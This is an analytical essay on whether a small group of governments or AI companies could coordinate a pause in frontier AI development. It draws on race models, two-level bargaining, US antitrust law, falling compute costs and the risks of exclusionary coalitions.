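The number of racers, the closeness of the race and beliefs about the danger are easy to confuse, because when one changes, another often does too. Suppose three teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues have skills of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, all three know this, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so the risk of disaster is 80%. If two teams merge, two remain, but the risk depends on which two merge. If the best two merge and keep a skill of 1.0, they are 0.6 ahead of the third and can take every precaution, so the risk falls to zero. If the second and third merge instead and reach a skill of 1.0, the gap disappears and the risk rises to 100%.

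A third country with frontier compute would therefore matter most if it could challenge the leader. One that stayed far behind would not change the leader's choice in this model, though it could still cause an accident of its own.

A race between the United States and China has the fewest possible racers, but the two may also be close together. American export controls could widen the gap. Gan estimates that halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, which would give inspectors more time. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the follower becomes harder to persuade to pause as it falls further behind.

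Beliefs about risk can matter more than the number of racers or how close they are. In the example with two equal states, which assumed a 15% risk from racing, each would join a joint pause if it thought the harm from losing control would be more than 0.76 times the value of a safe win. With the same number of states and the same gap between them, a government that put the risk at 1% but expected the same gain in speed would join only if it thought the harm would be more than about 25 times that value.

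If governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, a larger group is more likely to include one that sees little danger. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player determines how much risk everyone faces. But limiting an agreement to two countries doesn't help if one of them is the sceptic, as Trump's remarks suggest the United States may be.

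## Can governments be counted as single members, and will the group stay small?

Counting only two governments treats each as one member with one set of interests, and assumes that no other government will soon have enough compute to matter. President Trump speaks for the United States abroad, but a pause would also need the cooperation of Congress, the courts and the companies that own the chips. Many Americans with influence over AI disagree with him. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of those four companies, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary.

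### Bargaining at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game played at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with domestic legislators, ministries, companies and voters at the other. Putnam called all the agreements that a country's domestic groups would accept its "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting deal only on terms that lie in both win-sets.

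Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many AI chips China may run for every 100 American ones. A majority of the Senate would accept any number up to 60, and the groups that matter in Beijing would accept 40 or more, so any number from 40 to 60 could pass. But a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. If the highest number two-thirds would accept is 45, the range shrinks to 40 to 45 and the United States gets better terms. If the highest is 35, there is no deal, even though most senators would accept one.

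Opposition at home can be a bargaining advantage. In the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, American officials warned Panama several times that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Putnam thought that a dictatorship's negotiators can agree to more but are easier to pressure, because they can't claim as convincingly that opposition at home limits them. Domestic approval doesn't always involve a vote, though. Japan's military had a special role in approving the London naval treaty of 1930. Outsiders know little about who in Beijing could block an AI pause.

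A government may also break a promise it meant to keep, which Putnam called involuntary defection. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. The threat of retaliation can deter a government from cheating on purpose, but it doesn't enable a government to keep its promise after losing a vote at home. American presidents can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs by making a political commitment instead, but that isn't legally binding. Barack Obama did this with the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, and his successor withdrew from it three years later.

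Domestic division can also make agreement easier. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to end the price controls on domestic oil that encouraged imports. Putnam found that a powerful minority within each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. These minorities had been losing the argument until foreign pressure and the offer of something in return helped them win. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured the stimulus and let other leaders appear to push him into it. The three governments carried out almost everything they had promised.

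A pause might divide countries internally in a similar way, because the main costs would fall on AI companies, their investors and their suppliers, while everyone would share the safety benefits. American supporters of a slower pace and Chinese officials who worry about losing control could each use the other country's offer as an argument at home. But the Bonn deal depended on minorities inside the governments, and the best-known American supporters of a pause do not work in government.

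Putnam also argued that a concession is worth making if it wins over people who could otherwise block the deal, regardless of its value to their country as a whole. Looser export controls could be such a concession, because Nvidia would gain sales in China and have less reason to lobby against a pause.

Domestic groups will accept a wider range of agreements if they fear what will happen without one. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Both countries' win-sets might grow after a worse incident and shrink after several quiet years.

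These domestic groups also affect how reliable a small agreement is. If three bodies in each of two countries must consent, and each consents independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all six consent is 0.53. If each government acted as one member, the chance would be 0.81. In practice the bodies influence each other, as they did before and after Bonn, so the true difference could be much smaller.

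### Companies and antitrust law

Companies own about 80% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, so they might try to pause without waiting for governments. In the United States, antitrust law makes this risky.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. But they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal per se, whatever its purpose. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

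Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a valid defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A 1984 case about televised college football might help AI companies more. The Court applied the rule of reason because sports leagues can't exist without some agreements between teams, although it still ruled against the NCAA.

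The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and any company building a similar model should pause until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement for a court to condemn, but no company is bound to pause. A formal contract between the companies is the most binding option and carries the most legal risk. Felstead finds it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor. But he points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also be evidence of an illegal agreement.

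CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four subscribers to AI services have already sued these companies, accusing them of agreeing to slow development after Amodei published his essay on pacing in September 2026. A few public statements of support may not amount to an agreement, but a formal pause would be easier to challenge in court. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If a court found that a one-year pause had reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $2 a month each, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the companies would owe $3.6 billion.

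Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

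Lehane may be right about talking, but the law is less clear about a joint slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department allows competitors to share technical information about cyber threats. The statement doesn't clearly cover joint decisions about release dates or the pace of development. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted agency guidance instead. Such guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

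A law that required companies to stop at a stated capability would largely solve the problem, because companies obeying a law are not conspiring. But the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected broad legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The administration has relied on a voluntary accord, signed in September, that covers internal controls and audits and has no formal means of enforcement. A binding pause between companies would therefore still need the American government to act, if only to give them legal protection.

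### Could a few executives settle it?

In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, doubted that coordination was as hard as people assume. She pointed out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all lead AI companies or laboratories while warning of a huge danger, and asked what would stop them if they decided together to pause. She thought such wealthy and capable people could probably get others to cooperate and work out how to police the deal. She also asked whether China's leader was really immune to reason or incentives.

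Five months later, Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace on the day he published it, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes. This partly supports Grace, because the executives were able to agree quickly. But Amodei had proposed a slowdown, not a halt, and the public endorsements did not bind anyone to a limit on training.

One reply to Grace is that most of these executives don't fully control their companies. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days because nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors backed him. An executive who stopped building better models might lose the support of staff and investors. Hassabis runs DeepMind for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which could replace him. Musk has more control over his companies but still needs investors to pay for chips.

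The executives may also distrust each other more than they fear AI. In a 2019 paper that Felstead cites, Amanda Askell and her co-authors described safety as a collective action problem among developers. Felstead adds that each company may believe it is more careful than its rivals and should therefore keep going. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. No company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

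Some executives may prefer the gamble of a race to sharing with a rival. Suppose an executive values outright victory at 1, an equal share with one rival at 0.4, and a loss or a disaster at 0. If a race carries a 10% risk of disaster and gives each company a 45% chance of winning, its expected value to the executive is 0.45, so the executive would prefer racing to sharing even with better inspections.

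Grace's list also leaves out Meta and every Chinese company. Adding them would make the group larger than the four-firm markets in which Huck and colleagues found no restraint. These replies make a private deal unlikely, but the executives could still ask for a rule that binds everyone, like Schelling's hockey players, even if none of them will stop alone.

### How long would the group stay small?

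Any agreement between the governments that hold frontier compute today would have to last while dangerous training became cheaper. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a training run that needs 100,000 chips today.

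| Time since the pause began | Chips needed if compute halves every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55,000 | 35,000 | 19,000 |
| 5 years | 5,100 | 550 | 24 |
| 10 years | 260 | 3 | Fewer than 1 |

After one year, the run would still need a large cluster. After five years at the middle rate, it would need 550 chips, which would cost less than $20 million at about $30,000 each. Nearly any government and thousands of companies could afford that, so counting states would no longer measure how many parties could break the pause.

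The ten-year figures are hardly believable, because a few chips could not hold a large model in memory. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also found that most past savings came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. A state with few chips would gain less from such changes, and a ban on large runs would make new changes of this kind harder to discover. But researchers could use existing AI systems to look for savings. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict some research as well as compute.

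The number of capable states also depends on how far today's models are from the dangerous level. If a dangerous system would need a hundred times as much compute as today's run of 100,000 chips, it would still need about 55,000 chips after five years at the middle rate, and about 300 after ten. A small group of governments could therefore police a pause for five years, but probably not for ten.

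Followers can also catch up by copying. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but matching it six months later is cheap. Their example is DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about 2,000 chips for less than two months, which excludes research and failed attempts. A follower may therefore need little compute, but under a strict pause it would have no newer model to copy.

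DeepSeek v3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. By September 2026 Mozilla put the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Mozilla promotes open-source software, so it has some interest in reporting a small gap. The two estimates also may not be directly comparable.

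If open-weight developers kept working up to the pause's limit, anyone might be able to download a model within a year that is as good as the best one when the pause began. Many of these developers are Chinese, so the Chinese government would have to join. Over five or ten years, users could adapt the downloaded models with far less compute than the original training took. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a long pause would need rules on releasing models as well as on training them.

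Other states are also building large clusters. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and OpenAI and its partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, 200 megawatts would power about 140,000 H100s, more than the 100,000 needed to reach 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Humain, a Saudi state company, planned to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. The European Union also planned several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

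Companies often announce more than they build, and Trump's threat to stop American companies from building data centres overseas could delay the Abu Dhabi site. All these projects also depended largely on American chips. During a one-year pause, Washington could keep most new hosts from expanding by refusing to license more chip exports. A five-year pause would have to cover the Gulf states, South Korea and the European Union if they completed their plans, because export controls can't retrieve chips that have already arrived. In ten years China might be exporting advanced chips, in which case American controls would not be enough.

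### Should the group stay small on purpose?

The governments that already hold frontier compute could try to keep others from acquiring it. With fewer holders, there would be fewer sites to inspect and, if states compete for a lead, a smaller coalition could gain from a pause. The chip controls that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed would exclude rogue states this way. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argued for a coalition of democracies that would limit its adversaries' access to chips, build a lead, and then share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries in return for their support. In June 2026 he wrote that AI models were now tools of national strategic consequence. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he still wanted democracies to lead and coordinate.

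His version of a small group leaves out China, which has the second-largest share of frontier compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, his September essay openly aimed to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily called the plan a "club" that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and objected that a global framework without China was "not quite global". China Daily speaks for a government that wants American chips, but its objection is sound for any pause a Chinese company could break.

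Amodei's best reply is that the lead comes before the bargaining, since a rival that can't win has more reason to accept a deal. His September plan did include global cooperation as its last step. The disagreement is about whether an excluded state will accept terms because it has fallen behind or put more money into its own chips, as China is doing. The model by Roussel and colleagues somewhat supports the objection, because the state that kept racing in it was often a state that was far behind.

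The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets only five states keep nuclear weapons, shows that exclusion can produce holdouts. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended India's nuclear tests that year in an article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Nearly every other state did join, but in return for accepting a lower status they received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five would negotiate disarmament.

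A group that included both the United States and China would avoid the largest holdout, but the two could make a deal at everyone else's expense. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China would presumably be one of those countries, so its position might change if the United States offered it an equal place.

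Olson's theory gives a reason to take this worry seriously, because if small groups organise more easily, they do so for selfish purposes as well as shared ones. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he argued that narrow organisations will seek benefits for their members even when this costs society far more than the members gain. A group that bears a share *F* of society's losses will profit from any policy whose total cost is less than 1/*F* times the group's gain. A lobby with 1% of a country's income, for example, could profit from a policy that costs society up to a hundred times what the lobby gains.

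The United States and China together have about 43% of world income. Suppose they used a pause to shut other countries out of the AI market, and this gained them 10 but caused a worldwide loss of 20, shared in proportion to income. Their share of the loss would be 8.6, so they would come out 1.4 ahead while everyone else lost 11.4. A group with 85% of world income would reject the same policy, because it would bear 17 of the loss to gain 10. Olson called such broad groups "encompassing". He also expected narrow groups to keep newcomers out once they had gains to divide.

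Critics see the same motive in the companies. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the large companies sincerely believe in the danger, but that cheaper competitors also threaten their business. Cohere competes with these companies and would itself gain if regulators left smaller companies alone.

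A pause could also concentrate power within countries. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a few people who controlled the most capable AI might seize power, because they would no longer need the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped past coups. A pause that began before anyone built such systems would reduce this danger while it lasted. But if two governments kept the only large clusters and the right to decide when training resumed, they would decide who could build those systems afterwards.

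Supporters of a small group can answer that a pause would also make excluded states safer, and that giving every state a veto might prevent a pause. These are good reasons to let only a few states hold frontier compute, but they don't justify letting only those states make the rules. Other members could, for example, help decide on inspections by majority vote, or have a guaranteed right to use existing models. The United States and China would then have to accept that others could outvote them, although either could leave the agreement and resume training.
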